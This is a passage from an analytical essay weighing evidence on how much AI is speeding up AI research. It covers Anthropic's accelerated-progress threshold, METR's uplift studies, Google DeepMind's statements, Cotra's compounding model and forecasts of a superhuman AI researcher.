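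The estimate also bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. It is met if Anthropic either observes that pace or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so even in hindsight, people with access to internal data can disagree about an arrival date.

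### A pilot experiment and a rival company

METR has also begun to measure uplift by experiment. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to shorten the run time of a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

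The random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey. But 1.8 compares two AI models, so it can't be used directly in the uplift formula, which compares working with AI to working without it. If Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed on the task, Fable 5 raised uplift from 2 to 3.6, and uplift minus one doubled 1.4 times. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of only 1.2, the same result means uplift minus one doubled 2.5 times. The pilot also covers one task with a clear measure of success and leaves out the time people spend waiting for computers, so a company's progress would not speed up by the same factor.

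In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

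A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International carried the interview under the title *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true, because AI may have helped with the newest models without changing the trend up to October. The October report is more useful for a forecast because it describes a measured rate, while his remark gives no number to put into a formula.

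In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) cites Google's recent models as evidence against the idea that AI uplift now decides which company leads. Google caught up on public benchmarks even though its research automation results look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If uplift were the main driver of progress, the company with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

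### Whether the speed-up will compound

Cotra argues that progress could soon accelerate much further, starting from how much AI must already be helping researchers. Faster researchers improve algorithms but don't add training compute. If half of all progress comes from algorithms, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

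Better algorithms in turn require experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a simple model in which both matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the usual growth in experiment compute, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on an uplift of about tenfold for the present, which is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

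An uplift of ten means that every researcher does ten days of work in a day, which hiring more people could not achieve. Cotra expects by default that uplift will grow as the models improve. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the loop as follows: a higher ECI provides more AI research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises ECI further. He takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Continued acceleration depends on whether the loop is strong enough without additional chips.

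Whether progress speeds up or slows down can depend on how much research relies on experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency needs twice as much research effort as the last, but makes AI good enough to supply three times as much labour. If only labour mattered, successive doublings would take 12, 8 and about 5 months. If experiments matter as much as labour, and experiment compute stays fixed, tripling the labour multiplies effort by only √3, or about 1.7. The same doublings then take about 12, 14 and 16 months, so progress slows down even though AI adds as much labour per doubling as in the first case.

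O'Shei (2026) makes this objection in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, arguing that AI can write code and prepare tests in hours instead of days, but a company still needs chips, electricity and clean data to find out whether an idea works. The AI Futures Project notes that companies with plenty of AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

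Tadepalli questions whether AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research built a model in which twice the usual experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

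Tadepalli also finds the staff's estimates implausible. Even a sevenfold uplift would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experiment compute, than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40 per cent of headcount or 30 per cent of team compute. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12.

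These answers come from another company and measure the gain over an AI that was already useful, so they don't refute METR's estimate. But the sceptical figures are consistent with each other. If the effects multiply, 1.24 from experiments and 1.12 from AI labour give 1.39, close to the 1.4 that METR found with all developers' models included. Dividing Anthropic's own 1.9 by the same 1.24 for experiments leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI. The public evidence makes some AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic likely, but it doesn't establish a tenfold uplift. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval that AI can't yet do so. That result limits the claim of a speed-up but doesn't contradict it, because AI can speed up research well before it can automate it.

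The cause matters for dates because it affects how long the speed-up lasts. AI uplift should grow as models improve, so the accelerating rows of the earlier table would apply. Extra experiment compute would keep progress at the higher speed only while companies could keep buying chips faster than before. For a gap of a year or less, the two cases differ by a few months at most. Starting from double speed, a ten-year gap would close in 2.2 years if progress kept accelerating and in 5 years if the speed stayed constant.

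### Dates that assume nobody slows down

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had previously put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, and that progress in other fields may have to wait for data from those fields.

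Many of the group's forecasts predate this condition. Before August 2026, the forecasters had not made clear whether they allowed for government intervention. Their supplementary materials implied that they did, but some forecasters explicitly assumed no intervention. Since then, all their dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. An older date and a newer one can therefore differ partly because the forecasters were answering different questions.

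A forecast of what will actually happen has to include the chance of a slowdown. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave an automated coder a 50 per cent chance of arriving by November 2027. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that regulation or a pause delays the coder well beyond that date. The unconditional chance of arrival by November 2027 falls to 0.7 × 50, or 35 per cent. The unconditional median moves to the date when the original forecast reaches 71 per cent, which is somewhere between November 2027 and April 2030, when it reaches 90 per cent.

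A milder policy would slow progress instead of stopping it. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run, partly so that the forecasters can estimate the effect of limits on computing power. In the simple example above, a rule that halved growth in training compute would lengthen a four-year wait to five years and four months. The original four-year forecast could not then be judged right or wrong, because the condition it depended on would not have been met.
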